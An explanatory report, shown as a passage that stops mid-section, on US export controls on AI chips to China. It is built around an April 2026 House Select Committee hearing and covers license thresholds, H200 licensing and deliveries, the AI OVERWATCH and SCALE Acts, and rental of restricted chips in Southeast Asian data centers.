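# Legal Purchases and Smuggling of US AI Chips by China, as Argued at the April 2026 House Hearing

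## The hearing and the rules on selling AI chips to China

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government license before sending the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Chinese AI companies still buy some American chips openly, within limits that Washington has changed several times. They also rent chips in data centers abroad and get others from smugglers. On April 16, 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" on these routes and related ones for chipmaking machines and AI models.

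The committee, usually called the Select Committee on China, deals with strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. It can investigate and make recommendations, but other House committees handle legislation. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, convened the hearing. André Carson of Indiana gave the opening statement for the Democrats, and Ro Khanna of California, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned the witnesses.

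Three people testified, as the House Select Committee Democrats had announced in *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China's Campaign* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI and emerging technology policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Kyle Chan is a fellow in the China center of the Brookings Institution.

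The House Select Committee on China published its own findings the same day in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), called the "committee report" from here on. The report dates from April, although some November 2026 news stories present it as new. Pearson (2026), in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, reported its release about half an hour before the hearing's scheduled start.

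### Which chips need a license

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, and training or running it means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip does many of these calculations at once. According to the committee report, an advanced logic chip performs the calculations, while high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it stores the data and moves it quickly. Developers of leading models connect thousands of these chips, and people in the field call the resulting processing power compute. Alperovitch (2026) wrote in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* that a country's compute depends on how many chips it has, how powerful they are and how well they work together.

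Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a license for it. For chips, the legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the president regulates "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and that the need for a license depends on the reason for the control and on the destination. The rules also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and reexports, in which a buyer in one foreign country ships the goods to another. So a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for Nvidia, the leading American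 designer of AI chips, can still be subject to BIS's rules after a dealer in Singapore has bought it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a chip's performance by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, an older chip, performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores more than twice as much. The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set limits at a score of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

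A chip below that line still needs a license for China, but the exporter has a better chance of getting one. Only much weaker chips need no license. The committee's examples are Nvidia's L20 and L2, which it calls near-threshold chips because their performance is just below the level at which a license is required.

BIS considers both the destination and the end user (the person or organization that finally uses the product). It places China in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, and it considers the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent company as well as the delivery address. Under the January 2026 rule, an American exporter that wants to send H200s to a company in Shanghai can get a case-by-case review. But BIS applies a presumption of denial if the exporter wants to send the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia, or if a dealer outside the United States wants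 to ship H200s onward to Shanghai. A presumption of denial is not quite a ban, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe it as "effectively barring" exports. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations. Exports to them need a license, which BIS often refuses.

These rules govern where a chip goes and who receives it. In April 2026, a Chinese company could still rent time on a Blackwell chip in Malaysia if someone else owned it, and neither party needed a license. The House Select Committee on China called restrictions on remote access "non-existent".

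### Chip rules from October 2022 to April 2026

- October 2022: The Commerce Department imposed license requirements on exports to China of certain advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer-related products. According to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), it also restricted "U.S. persons" from supporting some chip production in China.
- October 2023: BIS updated the controls to close loopholes in the first version, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.
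- January 2025: BIS introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the rule was a response to Chinese firms that lied to foreign foundries about what they were ordering.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipping the H20, a weaker chip. Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, describes the reversal as a quiet one.
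- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government.
- January 2026: The administration carried this out with a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips and with the January 2026 rule, which replaced the presumption of denial for H200s with case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, customers and testing.
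- February 2026: David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told another House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

The committee therefore met three months after a Republican administration had loosened the controls that the committee wanted to tighten.

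### What the committee meant by buying and stealing

In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar (2026) said that China is willing "to buy what they can, and steal what they cannot". He applied this claim to every layer of the AI stack: the machines that make chips, the chips themselves and the models that run on them. For chipmaking machines, he cited $38 billion of foreign purchases in 2024. He said that Chinese firms were doing everything they could to acquire chips "legally and illegally", and gave two examples: outright smuggling, and billion-dollar computing centers that Chinese companies build in countries such as Malaysia and use over the internet. His prepared statement does not mention the H200, although a president of his own party had recently opened the way for sales of it and comparable chips to China.

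Moolenaar wanted Congress to pass laws that would stop China from acquiring AI chips legally as well as illegally. He was objecting to both the smuggling and the rules themselves, and those objections need different evidence. Proof that a company broke the law supports stronger enforcement, but it does little to show that a permitted sale should have been forbidden.

Carson agreed about enforcement, and in *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* he urged the Commerce Department to pursue those who break the rules "with everything they've got". He added that immigration limits and cuts to research funding might leave the United States with less technology worth taking.

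The committee report is organized around the chairman's phrase. It opens with an introduction on China's dependence on Western suppliers. Three findings under the heading "What China Can Buy" then cover chipmaking equipment, AI chips and cloud computing. Five more, under "What China Must Steal", cover the servicing of restricted machines, shell companies that deceive foundries, chip smuggling, the copying of American models, and weak penalties. A recommendation to Congress follows each finding, usually to pass a named bill.

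In the second part, the committee says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense". Some of the conduct it describes is plainly unlawful, while other conduct "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". The law is unclear enough on two points that the committee asks Congress to act. It wants Congress to make BIS clarify that servicing certain machines in advanced Chinese chip plants is a violation, and to define adversarial distillation, the unauthorized training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a kind of controlled technology transfer. In the same part, the committee objects that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule allows Chinese designers to order certain chips from foreign foundries if they keep the transistor count below 30 billion.

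The finding on chips is titled "China lawfully procures large volumes of advanced AI chips", but its text describes sales of the L20 and L2 as relatively limited and the H200 as a chip that "could become" a major source over the coming months. Given this and Peters's statement in February, the large lawful volumes were mostly a forecast at the time of the hearing.

The committee's two headings therefore do not match the law, and three groups fit it better. Lawful channels are those that BIS has approved or deliberately left open. Unlawful channels involve exporting without the required license, usually with false documents. The third group consists of arrangements that complied with the text of the rules in April 2026 but that critics regarded as evasion.

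| Legal position in April 2026 | Channel | Heading in the committee report |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Buying near-threshold chips without a license | What China Can Buy |
| Lawful | Buying H200s with a US license | What China Can Buy |
| Lawful on paper but disputed | Renting restricted chips in data centers outside China | What China Can Buy |
| Disputed or unlawful, depending on who really owns the buyer | Buying through companies abroad that hide their Chinese ownership | What China Must Steal |
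| Unlawful | Smuggling chips and servers to China behind a false end user | What China Must Steal |

Purchases through hidden ownership are the hardest to classify as legal or illegal. If the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese and the exporter has no license, the sale of a restricted chip breaks the rules regardless of the delivery address. If investors have arranged for the parent to be formally based in another country, the same sale may comply. The legal status of renting chips has changed since the hearing, because BIS announced a rule on November 16, 2026 that restricts Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips.

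Moolenaar and the committee also refer to "China" as if it were a single buyer. The smuggling cases in the committee report involve companies, brokers and front firms, some of them run from the United States, and no Chinese government body appears as the customer in any of the summaries. The committee does show that the Chinese government approved lawful purchases of H200 chips by the technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

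### How much each witness said about chips

Only Alperovitch discussed both the legal and illegal channels in any detail. He wanted the government to grant no licenses for exporting advanced AI chips to China, which would end legal H200 sales there. He reviewed recent smuggling prosecutions, including the charge that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro helped divert about $2.5 billion of servers, and noted that many of the routes ran through Southeast Asia. He also included the conviction of a former Google engineer, who had stolen documents about chips, not the chips themselves. He supported technical checks on where exported chips are operating. He gave chip rental only a short paragraph, in which he cited ByteDance's plans to use Blackwell chips in Malaysia and called for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

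One sentence of *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) lists chip smuggling and "access to overseas compute resources", along with more efficient models, distillation and "other factors", as likely reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones. Chan does not describe how either channel works or estimate its size. He focuses on what the controls achieve, calling them "partial solutions" that slow Chinese AI in the near term while spurring China to make its own chips.

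Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, focused on the theft of software and knowledge. He wrote at length about distillation, trade secrets, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the deliberate corruption of training data. He cited an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own a fifth as much computing power as Google alone. Otherwise he mentioned chips only in passing, listing "hardware" among the things China steals, "chip diversion" among the methods that could grow worse with more state support, and "computing access and diversion" as one topic for a future intelligence assessment.

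At the hearing, Khanna asked whether distillation was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced models. According to the House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), Chan answered that it was a major issue but that "access to compute is up there". Mahmood raised the poor protection of model weights. Alperovitch said leading researchers had consistently given him two reasons for China's rapid progress: distillation and access to American compute.

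Press accounts obscured these differences. *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing* (IANS, 2026) opens by attributing to "lawmakers and experts" the warning that China uses both legal purchases and illicit networks to get chips, but among the experts this was chiefly Alperovitch's argument. The accounts also differ on who said that the Chinese Communist Party wants AI dominance by 2030 and "so it steals". IANS, an Indian news agency, credits Mahmood, while the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade advocacy group, presents much the same line as Moolenaar's main message. The remark is probably Mahmood's, since Mahmood's written testimony makes that argument and Moolenaar's prepared statement never mentions 2030. Both accounts agree on Chan's best-known remark of the day, that export controls are "not a panacea" but have given the United States some time.

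## Chips China can buy with a US license or without one

Chinese companies can lawfully buy two kinds of American AI chip: near-threshold chips, which need no license, and H200s, which do. The House Select Committee on China was more worried about the H200, which it thought could become a major source of compute. By December 2026 that had not happened. The US government approved about ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out of mainland China, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Meanwhile, Chinese companies ordered millions of weaker cards that stay within the US limits.

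### Chips just below the limits

Since October 2023, BIS has used two numbers to decide which data-center chips to control. One is the total processing performance explained earlier, or performance score for short. The other is performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the second number, a buyer could get around the first by connecting many small chips with low individual scores. An exporter to China needs a license, or in some cases must at least notify BIS first, if a chip has:

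- a score of 4,800 or more;
- a score of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more; or
- a score of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.

The L20 performs about 119.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 119.5 × 16, or 1,912. Because that is above 1,600, the outcome depends on its density. The chip measures about 609 square millimeters, so its density is 1,912 ÷ 609, or 3.14, just under 3.2. The smaller L2 performs about 96.5 trillion operations a second, for a score of 1,544. That is below 1,600, so its density of about 5.2 makes no difference.

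Nvidia made the L20 and L2 for the Chinese market after BIS published these limits. It did the same with the H20 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 anyway, because of its fast memory and connections. The L20 and L2 have slower memory and remained license-free.

The committee gave no sales figures for the L20 and L2, but the chips' weakness may explain why few were sold. An L20 has about an eighth of the H200's performance score and lacks Nvidia's high-speed link for connecting chips, so it is a poor choice for training large models.

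Other chips within the limits have since attracted far more interest. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which it described as a less powerful, export-compliant Nvidia product. Their combined list price exceeded $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card, according to a later Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The orders may not all be delivered, but they are large enough to suggest that the committee underrated this route.

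### How an H200 gets a license

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia. But under the January 2026 rule, case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so chips for China have to be shipped to the US first. All the steps below except the payment come from the rule's text, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

1. The exporter applies through BIS's online portal. It reports the chip's performance score, memory capacity, peak power use, and the speed of its memory and of its connections to other chips. It also explains any change to the design since launch. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit.
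2. The exporter shows that it is within the volume cap. The total processing performance it sends to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers in the same chip since launch. If those customers had received 1.8 million H200s, for example, 900,000 could go to China.
3. The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. It also certifies that production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for users in the United States.
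4. The exporter screens the buyer. It confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. The buyer describes how it checks its own customers and physically secures the chips.
5. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter gives BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not have remote access. The buyer must also agree not to pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS allows it.
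6. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the license. Meeting every condition earns the exporter a case-by-case review, which can still end in a refusal.
7. The US government collects its 25% tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China. Khawam notes that critics question the tariff's legality.
8. Before the chips leave, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment. It certifies that they are no more powerful than the application stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.

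The test in step 8 is the only condition an outsider must verify before every shipment, and it covers the chips, not the customer. BIS relies largely on the exporter's certifications and what the buyer has told the exporter to assess the buyer's conduct. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's permission. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found "significant verification challenges" and warned that buyers could redirect chips once they were inside China.

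The rule excludes military end users, yet Washington approved Tencent as a buyer, which the Defense Department identifies as a "Chinese Military Company". The rule and the department use different definitions, so the approval does not necessarily break the rule. It does show that the screening does not exclude every company the department links to the Chinese military.

Khawam puts the volume cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what China's own factories are expected to produce in 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the policy, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

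### What Beijing approved and what arrived

Chips licensed for export by the United States still need Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, reviews each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, an August 2026 article based on Financial Times reporting.

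When the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chips, citing security. After Trump's announcement on the H200 that December, the Chinese government called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, Khawam writes. In January 2026 it approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The approvals were conditional, and officials reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

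The committee's largest figures date from this period. It cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms, and that Chinese cloud providers had ordered hundreds of thousands more. The first figure came from approvals and the second from orders, so neither counted delivered chips. Later reports show that deliveries fell behind.

| Stage | H200s or buyers | Date of report in 2026 | Source |
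|---|---|---|---|
| Possible purchases after Beijing's first approvals | More than 400,000 | January | House Select Committee on China |
| Approval from Washington | 10 Chinese companies | May | AsiaOne |
| Total that Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 | July | AsiaOne |
| Chips Nvidia held, mostly for Chinese customers | About 500,000 | August | Tom's Hardware |
| Delivered to mainland China | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | August | Tom's Hardware |
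| Stored in Hong Kong, awaiting entry | About 600,000 | November | AsiaOne |
| Delivered to mainland China | About 10,000 each for several major internet companies | November | AsiaOne |

The November deliveries probably include the August ones, so adding the two rows would count some chips twice. Most of these figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, but official statements are consistent with them. In February, the Commerce Department's export enforcement chief reported no H200 sales, and in mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped.

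The firmest number comes from Nvidia, whose interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. She also said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the licensed products and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

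If Nvidia charged between $25,000 and $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 70,000 to 100,000 H200s. That is consistent with reports that several companies received 10,000 each, but it is far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong, so most of that stock was probably still unsold, at least in Nvidia's accounts. Even the chips sold to Chinese customers may not have entered the mainland, since Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong. The evidence suggests that tens of thousands of licensed H200s, perhaps somewhat more, were in mainland China by late 2026. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported that quarter.

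Few H200s were delivered because Beijing was holding back chips that its own companies wanted, mainly to keep them from depending on American suppliers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Khawam cites some analysts who see the restrictions as a negotiating tactic. Either way, Beijing could let the Hong Kong stock in quickly if it changed its mind, so the low number of deliveries is weak evidence of how many will arrive next year.

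### Whether the sales use up scarce memory and packaging

The committee also argued that H200 sales to China come "at the direct expense" of American AI capacity. Each H200 needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that mounts the memory beside the processor. If supplies of these are limited, each H200 sold to China leaves less for other buyers. The committee reported that TSMC's packaging lines were badly congested and that all three major suppliers of this memory had warned of demand exceeding supply in 2026. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly pressing Micron, one of the three, for as much memory as it could deliver at any price.

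Nvidia had answered this objection in December 2025, saying it was managing its supply chain so that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. Step 3 of the licensing process requires much the same assurance, but the certification covers only foundry capacity and delays to the exporter's own customers. The committee's worry extends beyond Nvidia's customers. Google designs its own AI chips and buys memory for them. If Nvidia's orders for H200 memory left Google short, Nvidia could still truthfully certify that none of its American customers had waited.

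Nvidia's published specifications also support the committee's position. The H200 and B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, with 141 gigabytes in an H200 and up to 192 in a B200. The B200 uses about a third more memory but has more than twice the performance score. The memory in 600,000 H200s would have been enough for about 440,000 B200s, which would provide considerably more compute. The comparison is less exact for packaging, because TSMC uses different versions of its process for the two chips. The comparison will also matter less over time, because Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, uses a later type of memory.

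Supply data do not show whether American buyers lost anything. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year, so the company could clearly expand production while it built H200s for China, though it might have expanded faster without them. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion and reports that rising costs led it to revise its prices. Those figures suggest a tight market, but they cannot show whether an American order waited because of a Chinese one. Waiting times for American customers and Nvidia's allocation of memory between the H200 and newer chips would be better evidence.

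The committee claimed that each H200 shipped to China eases Beijing's shortage of compute and takes memory and packaging from American and allied users. These effects can occur separately. Manufacturers had already used memory and packaging to make the chips in the Hong Kong stock, but Chinese AI developers were getting no compute from them. A ban on new production for China would save memory and packaging in future. Refusing to release finished chips to China would not recover those inputs, although Nvidia could still try to sell the chips elsewhere.

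### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The committee's first proposed remedy is the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875). Descriptions of the bill differ, partly because it changed and partly because some mention only one of its provisions.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on December 19, 2025. That version required the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any AI chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The notification requirement was modeled on the law on foreign arms sales.

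Mast's committee approved a revised text on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. Khawam explains that this version divides chips into two groups. For the first, which includes the H200, the Commerce Department must notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approves a license for China or another country of concern. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. For more powerful chips, including Nvidia's top Blackwell models, the department must refuse every application. It must also refuse applications for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that reaches the first group's processing limits, so companies could not repeat what Nvidia did with the H20.

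The revised text would also undo the January 2026 rule in practice, at least for a time. It would cancel existing licenses for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The performance limits would then stay fixed for at least 24 months, which is why Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) describes a ban on Blackwell sales for at least two years. Some accounts mention an 18-month bar, which does not match the text the committee approved. Blackwell sales would remain banned after the 24 months unless the government changed the limits, which it could do only after consulting Congress and finding that the change would not harm national security.

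The House Select Committee on China's summary of the bill is the least accurate. In its report, the committee says the bill would "require export licenses" for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and it repeats this description in a press release, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). H200s and Blackwell chips already need licenses for China. The bill would add congressional review for the H200 and mandatory refusal for stronger chips.

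Congressional review would probably stop few sales by itself. The president could veto a resolution against a sale, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms sales law, and none has blocked a sale. The process would force the administration to defend each license in public, which may discourage it from granting some. The cancellation of existing licenses and the mandatory refusals would affect sales much more directly.

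The bill appears to remain a proposal as of December 2026. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, announced plans for a companion bill in the Senate, and in April the Select Committee was still asking Congress to pass the House version. Nvidia kept selling under existing licenses into the quarter that ended on October 25, which the January text would have prevented. In mid-November, Reuters still described the licensing arrangement as in force, though with an uncertain future.

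### The SCALE Act

Moolenaar introduced the second remedy, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, on April 15, 2026, the day before the hearing. It would replace fixed performance limits with a limit that depends on what China can make itself. The House referred the bill to the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees.

The Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would measure the AI chips that China and other countries of concern produce. Each year the department would identify the best chip in regular mass production and limit American exports to no more than 110% of its performance. A Chinese chip would count only if its makers produced enough to meet at least 25% of the annual demand for AI hardware among buyers from all the countries of concern. If no chip qualified, the department would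 have to deny those buyers all exports of AI hardware and remote access to it.

Suppose annual demand is 4 million chips and Huawei makes 600,000 of its best model. That meets 15% of demand, so the model does not qualify, and the department refuses everything unless another Chinese chip does. If Huawei increases production to 1 million, the model meets 25% of demand and qualifies. If its performance score is 12,000, the department would allow American chips scoring up to 13,200. The H200, at about 15,800, would still be too powerful.

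China would probably fail the 25% test at first. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that, by one estimate, Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. But the bill compares Chinese production with demand rather than with American output, so Khawam's figures are more useful. They imply that China would make about 450,000 H200-equivalent chips in 2026, which would be less than 25% of demand if buyers wanted more than 1.8 million. Chinese firms have said they want millions. Since the test applies to one model at a time, the bill would most likely begin as a complete ban on licensed sales.

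Under a second limit, the department would presume against any license that raised the countries of concern's total AI hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States. That total would include Chinese-made chips, imported chips and chips abroad that their companies can use remotely. The bill also keeps most of the conditions in the January 2026 rule, including the 50% cap and independent testing.

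The House Select Committee on China's plain-language summary, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, describes exports as "permitted only up to 110 percent" of qualifying Chinese performance. The bill never requires the department to approve a sale, so Chinese companies would have no right to chips below that limit. One of the bill's stated aims is to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their home market with American hardware, yet it would keep that hardware out until a Chinese chip had won a quarter of the market.

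Neither bill does much about the first of the committee's two lawful routes. According to Khawam, the H20 probably falls below the processing limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act, although its memory speed may still bring it under the bill. The L20 and L2 have lower scores and much slower memory, so the bill presumably wouldn't cover them. The SCALE Act covers chips in the existing control categories. The L20 and L2 fall just outside those categories, so that bill wouldn't cover them either unless the Commerce Secretary added them by regulation. Chinese companies could keep buying them without a license even if Congress passed both bills.

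## Renting restricted chips in data centers outside China

Chinese companies that cannot import Nvidia's Blackwell chips can rent them in other countries, and until November 19, 2026, US export controls did very little to stop them. The largest arrangement that the House Select Committee on China described involved ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. A November 2026 rule requires a license for arrangements of that size, but a Chinese company can still rent about 330 B200s at a data center without one.

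### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network is not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the legality of chip rental to these opinions. BIS treated shipping hardware abroad, sending software, and making software available for download as exports, but a customer who logs in to a distant computer and receives only results gets neither the hardware nor the software. BIS left the 2009 opinion in place when it wrote the AI chip rules more than 13 years later.

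Those rules did restrict who could own the chips, because BIS has applied its license requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. Some exporters doubted that the requirement still applied after May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. BIS guidance issued on May 31, 2026 confirmed that the requirement had never lapsed, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

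ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy B200s without a license, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company. STR Trade's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that the May guidance did not require such companies to stop using or servicing chips if they were genuine data center operators and were otherwise following the rules.

The House Select Committee on China blamed controls that "focus only on where a chip is shipped, rather than who ultimately uses it". This slightly oversimplifies the controls, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also looked at the buyer's parent company. In one case it considered remote users too, as its January 2026 rule requires checks on those who rent licensed H200s in China. But in April 2026, a Singaporean company renting out much more powerful B200s in Malaysia did not have to tell BIS anything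 about its customers.

### From the purchase to the training run

A large rental of this kind worked roughly as follows before the November 2026 rule.

1. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent outside China agrees to supply computing power to a Chinese customer. The customer's commitment helps the company raise money for equipment it could not otherwise afford.
2. The company orders servers containing restricted chips and has them delivered to a data center in, say, Malaysia. The supplier needs no US license, because neither the destination nor the buyer is one for which BIS requires it.
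3. The company installs the servers and connects them so that thousands of chips can work on one task. It remains the owner and keeps the chips in its building.
4. The customer's engineers connect over the internet, from China or anywhere else, and load their training data and software. The chips run through the data many times, adjusting the model's weights as they go.
5. The customer copies the finished weights to its own computers or leaves them in the data center, where the same chips can answer users' requests. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but the government never enforced it.

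Only the second step involved exporting a controlled chip, and the nominal recipient was a Singaporean or Malaysian company. The Chinese customer got a trained model without ever possessing the hardware.

The committee wanted the law to treat remote access as "functionally equivalent to an export". For a single training run, that is nearly true, because the customer gets the same model whether the chips are in Johor or Shanghai. Over a longer period, possessing chips is more useful than renting them, because the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer. The US government can put pressure on an owner who wants to keep buying American hardware, but it has no comparable way to switch off a chip inside China. However, cutting off a customer does not recover models it has already trained.

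### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

ByteDance's partner was Aolani Cloud, a company in Singapore. The House Select Committee on China cited reports that the two were deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani reportedly had about $100 million of hardware before the deal, so the project cost some 25 times as much as its existing hardware was worth. Aolani probably could not have financed it without a customer of ByteDance's size.

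The cost comes to around $70,000 per chip, which is plausible if it includes servers and networking. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance score is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The number of chips is coincidentally also 36,000, so together they would score about 1.3 billion. This one rental deal would have exceeded the basic quota of 790 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries, including Malaysia, over a set period. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota to roughly 50,000 high-end chips of the time.

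The committee called Aolani an "offshore compute conduit" but did not allege that ByteDance owned it or that either company had broken the law. The committee listed the deal among the things China can buy. It printed no response from ByteDance or Aolani.

It is less clear what ByteDance wanted the chips for. The committee cited the deal as an example of Chinese companies training their most advanced models abroad. Alperovitch also cited it, but he wrote of "plans" to meet growing worldwide demand for AI from ByteDance's customers, which sounds more like running finished models than training new ones. ByteDance could have done both on the same chips. Neither account gives the number of chips working by April, so the 36,000 figure is best read as the size of the project.

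Alibaba is a clearer example of training. The committee cited a report that the company was training its latest Qwen models at data centers in Southeast Asia so that it could use Nvidia chips. The committee did not name the data centers or give the number of chips, and it again included no reply from the company. Alibaba also committed to becoming the main customer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

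The committee read these reports as showing that Chinese companies train their best models on American chips abroad and use Chinese chips at home mostly for less demanding inference. If that is right, rented chips matter more than one would expect from their number, because companies use them for the work Chinese chips are least suited to.

### The remedies urged in April

Alperovitch recommended "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. The stated aim was to prevent Chinese companies from training models on chips outside China. Identification alone would not achieve that. Aolani presumably knew that its customer was ByteDance, and in April that knowledge created no legal obligation. The rules would help once some customers were barred from renting, because they would make it harder for those customers to use a front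 company or spread their orders over several accounts.

The heading of the House Select Committee on China's recommendation calls for prohibiting Chinese entities from using restricted chips through the cloud, but the text beneath it only asks Congress to direct BIS to require a license. BIS would use two kinds of restriction. One would apply to "U.S. persons" and cover cloud companies located in the United States. The other would apply to the end use of exported chips, and would require a supplier to get a license if it knew that a foreign data center was going to rent the chips to a Chinese company.

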